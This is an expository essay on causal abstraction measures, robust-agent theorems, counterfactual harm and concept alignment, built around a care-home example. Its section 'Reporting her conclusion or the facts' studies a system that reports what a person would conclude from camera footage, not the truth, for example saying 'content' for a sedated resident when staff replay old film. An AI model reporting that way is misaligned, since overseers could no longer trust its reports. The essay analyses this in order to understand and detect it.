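A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a coarser one. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) uses a definition in which an abstraction specifies the relevant variables of the detailed model, assigns each of them to a variable of the coarse model, and assigns their values to coarse values. Several detailed variables may share a coarse variable, and several detailed values may share a coarse value.

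An abstraction is interventionally consistent if intervening in the detailed model and translating the result into coarse terms always gives the same distribution as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. Zennaro and colleagues measure any disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. With divergences measured in nats, the distance ranges from 0 to about 0.83. The overall error is the largest distance across a chosen list of interventions and outcomes.

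The first example compares models from two laboratories. In Lab A's model, smoking leads to tar deposits and tar leads to lung cancer. Lab B's model contains only smoking and a health index with two values. The abstraction matches smoking in one model with smoking in the other, matches cancer with one value of the index, and leaves out tar.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: probability of cancer | 0.10 | 0.34 |
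| Lab B: probability of the matching value | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.385 | 0.336 |

The overall error is therefore about 0.385. Lab B's model is inaccurate, but it contains the information that smoking is bad for health. Zennaro and colleagues compare it with a model with one variable that can take only one value. That model's error is 0, because every result translates to that value with probability 1. Choosing the abstraction with the smallest error would therefore mean choosing the model that contains no information.

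Measuring consistency in coarse terms favours merging outcomes. Passing two distributions through the same function never increases the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, and can reduce it. Merging outcomes in both calculations therefore never increases the error, and it may hide a disagreement.

Merging interventions, by contrast, can introduce error. Suppose staff give each resident either a sedative, which always sedates, or a vitamin pill, which never does. A coarse model that merges the two into "a pill" must assign both the same probability of sedation. The best value is one half, which leaves an error of 0.46. A modeller can make the model perfectly consistent, with an error of 0, either by separating the two pills again or by merging content residents with sedated ones. The second repair also makes the model smaller. An automatic search for small, consistent models would therefore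 tend to remove the distinction that shows why the choice of pill matters.

### Four ways to compare the two levels

Zennaro and colleagues define four measures. They differ in which model the intervention starts in and which model's terms are used to compare the results. Some require translating coarse values into detailed ones, which is ambiguous when several detailed values have been merged into one. The method then divides the probability equally among those detailed values. The last three columns of the table show the measures for the two pills, assuming each coarse model makes the best predictions it can.

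| Measure | Intervention starts in | Results compared in | Merge pills only | Merge conditions only | Merge both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | detailed model | coarse terms | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional information loss | detailed model | detailed terms | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | coarse model | coarse terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
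| Interventional superresolution consistency | coarse model | detailed terms | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

Only interventional information loss detects all three merges. Zennaro and colleagues prove that it is always at least as large as every other measure, and that superresolution information loss is never larger than any of them.

The last measure misses the double merge because it translates "give a pill" back into the detailed model as giving half the residents the sedative and half the vitamin, which leaves half sedated. The coarse model's single condition also translates back to half content and half sedated, so the two results match. Zennaro and colleagues warn that dividing an intervention equally in this way may make no physical sense, and mention a version by Rischel and Weichwald in which the modeller specifies the translation. In the care home, someone might keep a resident still by giving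 her a good book or a sedative. A model whose only intervention is "make her still" cannot be used to judge that intervention until someone specifies which of the two it means.

The choice of measure also affected which groups an algorithm formed. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues used a twelve-variable toy model of lung cancer. The algorithm had to combine coughing and fatigue into a health index with two values, so that a small model could predict the effect of smoking on the index. The algorithm tried every way of grouping the four combinations of symptoms.

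The most consistent grouping, with an error of only 0.029, put patients who had both symptoms together with patients who had neither, and put patients with exactly one symptom in the other group. The small model predicted the size of the combined group very well, although almost anyone would value having both symptoms differently from having neither. When the algorithm minimised information loss instead, it separated patients with both symptoms from everyone else, with a loss of 0.160.

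The simulation then used each index to predict car accidents, which in the full model depend partly on fatigue.

| Probability of a car accident | If nobody smokes | If everybody smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Index chosen for consistency | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Index chosen for low information loss | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Neither index gives accurate predictions, but the more consistent one is much worse.

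Information loss, like mutual information, does not depend on what anyone values. If the two pills were a heater and a fan, and the outcomes were "warm" and "cool", every number in the pill table would be the same.

### Consistent models with different populations

A coarse model can be perfectly consistent with a detailed one and still be wrong about how common something is. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives an example where the detailed model's variables are environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and the coarse model omits stress. In both models, 12% of people get cancer if nobody smokes and 62% do if everybody smokes, so the error is 0.

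Unlike the 2023 measures, the study's measure of information loss uses the coarse model to reconstruct the probability of every combination of the detailed variables, then compares the result with the true probabilities. The loss is about 0.44, higher than the 0.37 for a model with a single value. The study attributes the high figure to a difference in smoking rates, which are 24% in the detailed model and 80% in the coarse model, rather than to the missing variable. Changing the coarse model's rate to 20% lowers the loss to 0.24 and leaves the consistency error at 0.

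The smoking rate doesn't affect what happens if everybody smokes, but it matters for interpreting a diagnosis. A patient with cancer has a 63% chance of being a smoker in the detailed model and a 95% chance in the coarse one. Similarly, two models of the care home could predict identical effects for a sedative even if 1% of residents are sedated in one model and half are in the other. Their estimates of how good life in the home is now would then differ by 0.49. To catch this, a tester has to include "carry on as usual" among the policies she compares.

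Zennaro and colleagues propose choosing abstractions by adding the two scores, with a weight that sets how much information loss counts. They also suggest that a custom measure could give more weight to the more important parts of a system. Such a measure would be able to reflect a person's values, for example by counting only the information lost about residents' condition.

### Choosing the interventions and outcomes

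The assessment set is the list of interventions and outcomes that count in the comparison. The 2023 study describes four kinds. The complete set pairs every group of coarse variables that someone could change with every separate group of outcomes. The causal set keeps only the pairs in which the intervention can affect the outcomes. The parental set pairs each variable with its direct causes. A custom set contains whatever pairs the tester chooses.

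A longer list of interventions can make an abstraction less accurate for a particular question. In a second simulation, a lab wanted to know how changing people's environment affects their risk of lung cancer. The algorithm chose an abstraction to suit the list it was given, and the lab then compared the two models' answers to its question. The probabilities differed by 22 to 28 percentage points with the longer causal set, and by 11 to 18 with a custom set aimed at the question. Zennaro and colleagues explain that the longer list forced the algorithm to compromise between interventions the lab cared about and others it did not.

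A short list can miss errors that appear only when interventions are combined. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an abstraction can have no error for two interventions made separately and still be wrong when both are made at once. A model could be right about a sedative and a painkiller separately but wrong about a resident who takes both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten variables already allow 57,002 pairs in the complete set.

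Some losses also go undetected whichever pairs the assessment set contains, because those pairs can include only variables that have a counterpart in the coarse model. If the coarse model keeps a condition variable but merges its values into one, the information loss measure includes that merge. But if the coarse model drops the variable, as happened to tar in the lung cancer example, none of the four measures detects the loss. The 2022 measure avoids this problem because it reconstructs all the detailed variables, including those left out.

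Translating interventions also needs rules. Early work by Rubenstein and colleagues required agreement only for a set of interventions of interest. Beckers and Halpern (2019) and then Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2020) introduced stronger definitions to exclude degenerate abstractions that this approach would allow, according to Zennaro and colleagues. The 2020 paper, *Approximate Causal Abstractions*, also covers models that agree only roughly.

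Beckers and Halpern's main change was to derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states, so that a modeller can't choose the two separately to make a bad model look good. Even with this rule, a model can pass the consistency test while ignoring whether the care home's residents are sedated. The intervention "sedate everyone" leaves two situations possible, a warm room and a cool one. If the translation keeps only temperature, these correspond to model A's two states. The only intervention in model A that leaves both states possible is to do nothing, so "sedate everyone" translates to doing nothing. Model A then passes the test because sedating everyone doesn't change the room temperatures.

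*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes the set of permitted interventions an explicit part of any claim that two models agree. This is good practice, because "these models agree under intervention" means little unless the interventions are specified. For a given person, the set should include every realistic action that could change something she cares about, and the comparison should treat that thing as an outcome. If a computer will search for care plans, the set should also include plans that no staff member would consider, because the search may find them.

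### When the translation does all the work

A flexible translation can also undermine the test. Researchers who study neural networks often look for a map from a network's activations to the variables of a simple causal model. They then change the activations that correspond to one variable and check whether the network's output changes as the causal model predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any function, because under fairly mild assumptions some map then makes almost any network match almost any algorithm. They found such maps even for language models with random parameters, which could not do the task.

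An untrained network usually gives different activations to different inputs, so the activations keep all the information in the input. A complex enough map can work out the answer from them, as the connecting layer did in the stitching experiments. For example, a powerful map could learn to recognise sedation from an untrained network's activations on videos of residents, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the network itself has a concept of sedation.

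An accurate map, like a successful probe, is enough for someone who only wants to identify sedated residents, but it does not show that the network uses the distinction. Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, makes a positive result more informative but requires assuming that networks store concepts in a simple form.

### Must a competent agent keep the distinction?

An agent that fails to distinguish contented residents from sedated ones should sooner or later make bad decisions. If so, good performance in enough different circumstances would be evidence that the agent has kept the distinction, without anyone inspecting its model. People often take the good regulator theorem of 1970, an early version of this idea, to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the theorem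 shows much less than this, and they prove a stronger result.

The paper's first theorem concerns an agent that sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The permitted changes are local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on other variables, and random mixtures of these. The theorem states that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, directly or indirectly, including which variables affect which and all the probabilities.

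The proof looks for the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a nurse gains 1 by visiting a sedated resident or by leaving a content one in peace, and nothing otherwise. She can't see the residents before deciding. A tester doesn't know what share of residents, x, are normally sedated. He tells the nurse that staff have sedated a random fraction q of all residents, and gradually raises q. The share of sedated residents is now q + (1 − q)x, and the nurse should start visiting when it passes one half. The tester can therefore work out x from the value of q at which she switches, even if she never states it. If she switches at q = 0.495, x is 1%, and if she switches at 0.438, x is 11%. A nurse who relied on model A's fixed figure of 99% content would never switch, and would make the wrong choice for every resident once q reached 1.

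The second theorem covers imperfect agents, whose expected utility is always within δ of the best possible. Such an agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Conversely, the third theorem shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes, for any utility function that depends on the model's variables.

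Together, these results offer some hope for the person in the care home, because an agent trained for a different purpose could have a model that serves her values too. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. This knowledge would also help someone with different priorities.

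The theorems have several premises, and the first two limit what they can promise here.

- **Range of changes.** The agent must do well after local interventions on every variable in the environment, and after all mixtures of them. Few real agents face anything close to this, although Richens and Everitt expect that agents with a narrower range still learn part of the causal model.
- **No effect on the environment.** The agent's decision must not change the variables that its utility depends on. This fits a nurse who only labels residents, but it excludes a planner whose decisions determine who is sedated. Richens and Everitt believe that they could remove this premise.
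- **Dependence on the environment.** No single decision rule may be best in all environments.
- **No coincidences.** The theorems hold for almost all environments, and the exceptions need finely balanced probabilities or utilities.

The theorems also concern the agent's utility, which may not be the person's. Suppose an agent scores 1 for each sensor reading it guesses correctly. Sedation affects the readings, so the first theorem applies to it, and a perfect agent must know the difference between 0.50 and 0.60. But an agent that used 0.501 for everyone would never lose more than about 0.2 per guess, whatever anyone did to the residents or the sensor. An examiner who tolerates losses of that size can't tell whether the agent distinguishes sedated residents from content ones, yet confusing them can reduce the person's utility by 0.99. If the sensor did not respond to sedation, sedation would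 not affect the agent's utility, and even perfect performance would not show whether the agent had kept the distinction.

A 2025 paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues extends the argument to agents whose actions change their environment. They prove that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, each involving a sequence of steps, its choices can be used to estimate the probabilities with which its actions change the environment's state. The estimates become more accurate as the sequences get longer. The guarantee does not hold for an agent that cares only about the immediate next step. An agent that changes its environment is closer to a care planner, but the proof assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the planner observes only "warm" or "cool", those are the only states in the theorem.

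## Counterfactual questions and human judgements

Two models can make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention, yet differ on whom a treatment harms. Whether a treatment harmed a resident depends on what would have happened to that same resident without it. This is a counterfactual question about the world, and a causal model can be used to answer it. Other counterfactual questions are about a person's own judgement, and only she can answer them, such as whether she would still value two cases equally if she knew one more fact about them.

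### A drug that affects nobody or everybody

Suppose half of infected residents recover within a week if they all take a certain drug, and half recover within a week if none of them do. In the no-effect model, the drug makes no difference to anyone. In the cure-and-harm model, it cures half the residents and harms the other half, who would have recovered without it.

In *Comment*, a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, Pearl (2000) points out that there are only four possible response types when the treatment and the outcome each have two values. The two models assign different proportions to these types.

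| Response type | No-effect model | Cure-and-harm model |
|---|---|---|
| Well with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Ill with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Well only with the drug (cured) | 0% | 50% |
| Well only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 50% |
| Total well if everyone takes it | 50% | 50% |
| Total well if nobody takes it | 50% | 50% |

Both models need only one fair coin flip per resident. In the no-effect model, heads means the resident gets well with or without the drug, and tails means she stays ill either way. In the cure-and-harm model, heads means she gets well without the drug and stays ill with it, and tails means the reverse. To answer a counterfactual question, we infer how the coin landed, change the treatment and run the model again with the same flip. Suppose a resident took the drug and is still ill. In the no-effect model, her coin landed tails, so she would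 have been ill anyway. In the cure-and-harm model, it landed heads, so she would have been well without the drug.

A randomised trial measures only the last two rows of the table, so no trial, however large, can distinguish these models. Records of ordinary care can't either, if the decision to give the drug is unrelated to how a resident would respond. The total variation distance between the models is 0 for outcomes under every policy, but 1, the maximum, for response types. Weighting outcomes by utility doesn't distinguish the models either, because both give each outcome the same probability.

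### Harm, blame and consent

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain why someone might care about response types. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but they write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

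They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, which here is no treatment. Harm is the expected amount by which the patient would have been better off under the default, counting only the cases where she would have been better off. Benefit is the expected amount by which she would have been worse off, counting only the cases where she would have been worse off. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the two actions. Someone who wants to avoid harm can subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly that person objects to harm.

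| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by the treatment, but would have survived without it | 0% | 10% |
| Utility after the harm penalty, with λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Blame depends on the same distinction. If a patient dies after Treatment 1, the disease killed her. If she dies after Treatment 2, the treatment did, and there is a 50% chance that she would have lived without it.

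Consent to treatment can also depend on a difference that death rates don't show. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) describes a hypothetical trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Either the drug affects nobody's survival, or it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. It also relieves pain for a while. If it affects nobody's survival, anyone in pain can safely take it. If it kills one patient in ten, a patient with mild pain would probably refuse it, while one in unbearable pain might accept the risk for a 10% chance of a cure. Telling patients only that the drug leaves the death rate unchanged would withhold the fact that matters most to their decision.

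### What could settle the question

A trial does put limits on the share of people harmed, which Dawid and Senn (2023) derive in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Anyone the drug harms would be well without it and ill with it, so the share harmed can't be larger than the share who would be well without it or the share who would be ill with it. If the drug lowers the recovery rate, the share harmed must be at least as large as the drop. In the infection example, both shares are 50%, so the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 50% of residents. If 49% recovered with the drug and 21% without it, the range would be 0% to 21%. The upper and lower limits are equal only if everyone has the same outcome under one of the options, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

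The simplest way to get a single answer is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the drug never harms anyone. This selects the no-effect model by ruling out the alternative in advance. Pearl notes that data can sometimes refute monotonicity. In the infection example, the data can't confirm it, so anyone who relies on it needs other reasons, such as knowledge of how the drug works.

Pearl also suggests testing the same people repeatedly. If the infection came back every month, staff could give each resident the drug in some months and not in others. In the no-effect model a resident's result would never change, and in the cure-and-harm model it would change whenever her treatment did. The test assumes that she responds the same way each time, and it can't be used for an outcome like death.

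Mueller and Pearl use a third source of information, the choices people make for themselves. In their main example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% without it. In a later survey of men who chose for themselves, 70% took the drug, and the survival rate was 70% among both those who took it and those who didn't. Combining the two studies gives the figures that neither study could provide alone.

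| Share who survive | Men who choose the drug (70%) | Men who avoid it (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 70% (survey) | 0% (calculated) |
| Without the drug | 0% (calculated) | 70% (survey) |

In the top row, men who choose the drug make up 70% of all men, and 70% of them survive with it. They account for all of the 49% of men who survived with the drug in the trial, so none of the other men can survive with it. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row. The drug harms 70% of the men who avoid it, or 21% of all men, and saves 49% of all men. Women had almost identical trial results, but only 27% of the women who chose the drug survived, and by the same calculation it harms no women.

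These exact answers require a special pattern in the data. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) attributes the 21% figure to hidden determinisms, meaning groups whose outcome is certain, as shown by the two zeros in the table. The method also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population and that people respond to the drug the same way in both. Dawid and Senn doubt that these conditions often hold. In the infection example, a survey would add nothing unless residents' choices were related to how they would respond.

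Even a rough limit on the share of people harmed can be enough to decide whether to treat. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies models in which chance still affects a person's outcome after all its causes are fixed. It replaces monotonicity with a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, under which the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. It then applies a rule that allows treatment only if it benefits more than three times as many people as it harms. With the trial figures of 49% and 21%, the rule allows the drug only if it harms fewer than 14% of people. The table uses an invented survey in which the groups' outcomes are less extreme than those of the men above.

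| Data and assumption | Largest possible share harmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 21% | undecided |
| Trial and survey | 16% | undecided |
| Trial and survey, stochastic monotonicity | 11.5% | treat |
| Trial and survey, monotonicity | 0% | treat |

In the infection example, stochastic monotonicity would halve the largest possible share harmed, from 50% to 25%.

### Should anyone care about counterfactual harm?

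Dawid and Senn think doctors should ignore harm that nobody can observe. A doctor who treats whenever a drug raises the recovery rate will have more recoveries than one who follows any other rule with the same information about patients. They consider it unethical to give up recoveries to avoid such harm. They also argue that it makes sense to talk about what would have happened to a particular patient only if the universe is fully deterministic.

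Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that medical ethics often uses a different idea of harm. If trials show that two treatments work equally well on average, a doctor who gives either one meets the usual standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. On this view, a doctor does harm by choosing a treatment with worse expected results for similar patients, and trials can measure those results.

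They also identify when the share of patients harmed can change a decision. If saving a patient is as good as killing one is bad, only the difference between the share saved and the share killed matters, and a trial measures that difference. The share harmed matters separately only to someone who thinks killing a patient by treating her is worse than letting one die by not treating her.

Many people do think this, and how much weight to give it is a question of values, which we can't settle with a trial. Choosing Treatment 1 over Treatment 2 leads to no extra deaths, but refusing the drug in the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21% would lead to 28 more deaths per 100 patients. I think Dawid and Senn are right that accepting that many deaths needs a strong justification. But if a model leaves out response types, someone who would accept a slightly lower survival rate to avoid harming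 patients can't tell when she has that choice.

The distinction can also be useful to people who care only about recoveries. Suppose researchers look for a blood test that reveals a resident's response type. If the cure-and-harm model is correct, the test would let staff give the drug only to the residents it cures, and the recovery rate would rise from 50% to 100%. If the no-effect model is correct, the drug changes no one's outcome, so the money spent on the search would be wasted.

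### Questions about the person's own judgement

We can find out whether a person values the distinction between response types by asking her about two patients who took the drug and died. If she judges the deaths equally bad, we can ask whether she would still think so if she knew that one of the patients would have lived without the drug. If she changes her mind, a model that merges the two cases leaves out something she values.

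Counterfactual questions can reveal how a person groups any list of situations. In the care home, a tester would describe two residents to her identically, then add that one has a cool room. She still judges them alike, so the model can safely merge warm and cool rooms. If the tester instead adds that one resident is sedated, she no longer judges them alike, so the model has to keep content and sedated residents apart. Her answers give the tester the list of pairs that a world model should be checked for keeping distinct.

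She can sort the situations into groups without comparing every pair. She starts a group with the first situation, compares each new situation with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group whenever it matches none of them. For 1,000 situations that fall into two groups, this takes fewer than 2,000 questions, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

The shortcut works only if a person who judges A like B and B like C also judges A like C. Someone may see no important difference between 10 and 11 milligrams of a sedative, or between 11 and 12, and so on up to 50, yet see a large difference between 10 and 50. Her answers then don't form a partition, and following the chain would put every dose in one group. Comparing widely separated doses directly would reveal the problem. Questions about one fact at a time can also miss combinations. For example, a person may want a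 room to be warm only when the resident is awake. If every question about temperature concerns a sleeping resident, the answers will give the wrong impression of what that person wants.

### Inferring what a person has noticed

A system can also try to infer people's values from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the reward function that best explains what someone does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, point out that nearly all such methods assume the person plans well with an accurate model of her surroundings. Suppose someone waiting at a crossing stands in the bike lane because she hasn't noticed it. A system that assumes she knows about the lane may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

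People often plan with a simplified version of a problem, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. Someone who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement has a construal that merges them. Instead of inferring only the reward R from a person's behaviour ζ, their method infers R together with the construal T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In another of their examples, Alice wants coffee. She can get it from a bakery in a courtyard or from a fast-food restaurant on the street, and the only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building. She goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer doesn't know which place she prefers or whether she knows about the unlocked building, and starts out thinking the four combinations are equally likely. Her choice rules out the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it, so the probability that she prefers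 the bakery falls from one half to one third. An observer who assumes she knows the way would put it at zero. If she later goes to a branch of the bakery that opens onto the street, the only combination left is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

Rane and colleagues tested this with three mazes, each containing a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. Each simulated walker either used the notches or treated every obstacle as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow, which gave four scenarios. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one maze, so she went to yellow in the other two. The method that inferred only reward inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

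They then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether she knew about the notches. The table shows the share who correctly identified the preferred goal.

| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the notches | 99% | 98% |
| Ignores the notches | 70% | 98% |

People's answers about the walkers' preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's answers and at 0.757 with the reward-only method's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that the notches were hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take a construal into account after a hint, but not how often they would think of it without one.

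The policies that the two methods infer could differ greatly in value. The upper bound on the difference is γ × Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² times the largest error in the assumed transition probabilities, where γ is the discount factor and Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward. If γ is 0.9, rewards run from 0 to 1 and the largest total error for any state and action is 0.1, the bound is 9, and the largest possible value is 10.

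In the care home, a woman might keep choosing the quietest ward for her father because she doesn't know that staff sedate the residents there. A system that assumed she knew could conclude that she approves of sedation. The joint method would leave open whether she approves, and the system could then ask whether she would choose the same ward if she knew why it was quiet. But someone has to think to include sedation among the things she may not know. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that the notches were the relevant feature, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more.

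### Reporting her conclusion or the facts

If a system models the residents better than this person does, she could use it to find out directly which ones are content. But it is hard to know whether its answers describe the residents or only what she would have concluded herself.

Suppose the person watches the residents on film. In her model, states such as "content" and "sedated" determine what the film shows. The system predicts the same film with a different model, whose states may look nothing like hers. It could answer her questions in two ways:

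- **Translation.** The system works out which of its own states holds, uses a translation map φ to find the matching state in her model, and reports that state.
- **Imitation.** The system predicts what the film will show, works out what she would conclude from it, and reports her conclusion.

| What happens | What the film shows | Answer by imitation | Answer by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident reads contentedly | someone reading | content | content |
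| Resident is sedated | someone slumped in a chair | sedated | sedated |
| Resident is sedated, and staff replay yesterday's film | someone reading | content | sedated |

Developers would normally train the system on questions that people can answer correctly, such as those in the first two rows. Both methods give the same answers to these questions, so developers can't tell from a perfect score which one the system has learned. Adding cases like the third row could make things worse, because people judging from the film would label the resident "content" and the training would penalise translation.

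Imitation may also be easier to learn, because it requires only the two models, while translation also requires φ, which could be very complicated. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour imitation. This is plausible but unproven, since φ could turn out to be simple.

Better checks would help up to a point. If a nurse examined some of the residents, a system that imitated conclusions drawn from the film alone would give wrong answers for the replayed films. But the system could learn to predict the nurse's conclusions instead, and would then be wrong only when something would also fool the nurse. Each check that developers add makes imitation more complicated, because it has to predict the results of all of them. It is unclear whether imitation would ever become more complicated than translation.

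Another idea is to test the translation with a small change, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Making this change in the system's model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the change in the person's model. A translation that imitates the person's judgement fails this test when the film is a replay. The person concludes from the film that a resident is reading in front of a working camera, so turning the camera should shift the picture, but the replayed film stays the same. The test is hard to carry out because someone has to specify "turn the camera" in terms of the system's states, which people don't understand. The easiest way to do that is to look at how the film changes, but then the test relies on the film again, which it was meant to avoid.

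### Unknown distinctions, wording and lost concepts

People can't ask about distinctions they have never thought of. A person with no concept of bacteria will see outbreaks of illness in the care home as bad luck, and she won't ask which plan spreads fewer bacteria. But she can ask which plan will leave fewer residents coughing, and a system whose world model includes bacteria can take them into account when it answers. The system could also search for situations that she treats as the same but that lead to results she would consider very different, and report them to her. Both methods work for distinctions that matter because of their effects, but not for something she would value in itself and has never imagined, such as whether a deeply sedated resident still feels pain that leaves no outward sign. Someone would have to explain that possibility to her before she could say whether it mattered.

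Wording can also change the answers. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the answer is 21% when the question is how many men the drug harms, and 49% when it is how many are harmed by withholding it. Both figures come from the same table and differ only in which action counts as the default. A person may likewise approve of "keeping residents calm" and object to "drugging residents" when both describe the same care plan. A careful interviewer would describe what happens in neutral terms, ask about the same pair in several ways, and show the person any answers that conflict. If the conflict remains, the person may not yet have a settled view, and it would be a mistake to give the model a precise value on their behalf.

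The hardest case is a new model in which the old distinction doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose her reasons for being honest and working hard all come down to pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors. A helper who knows there are no ghosts still can't simply ignore them, because her other values depend on them. If someone asked what she would want if there were no ghosts, she could answer, but she might not trust her answer and might want time to think and talk to other people first. Her immediate reaction would then be poor evidence of what she values.

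More often, part of the old distinction survives. A detailed model of the brain might have no state called "sedated", only many measurements that vary by degrees. The person could still say whether she would judge two residents alike if only one could follow a conversation, or if only one could ask for a drink. Her answers would connect her values to variables in the new model, even without an exact counterpart for "sedated".

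The idea of harm may need the same treatment. Suppose Watson and Beckers's kind of model is right about the infection, and every resident has a 50% chance of getting well with or without the drug. In their calculation, a quarter of residents would be ill with the drug and well without it, purely by chance. Someone who wanted a drug that never harms anyone would have to decide whether those residents count as harmed. She might decide that she had only ever wanted the drug not to lower anyone's chance of recovery. Stochastic monotonicity would then be exactly the condition she wanted, and this drug meets it.
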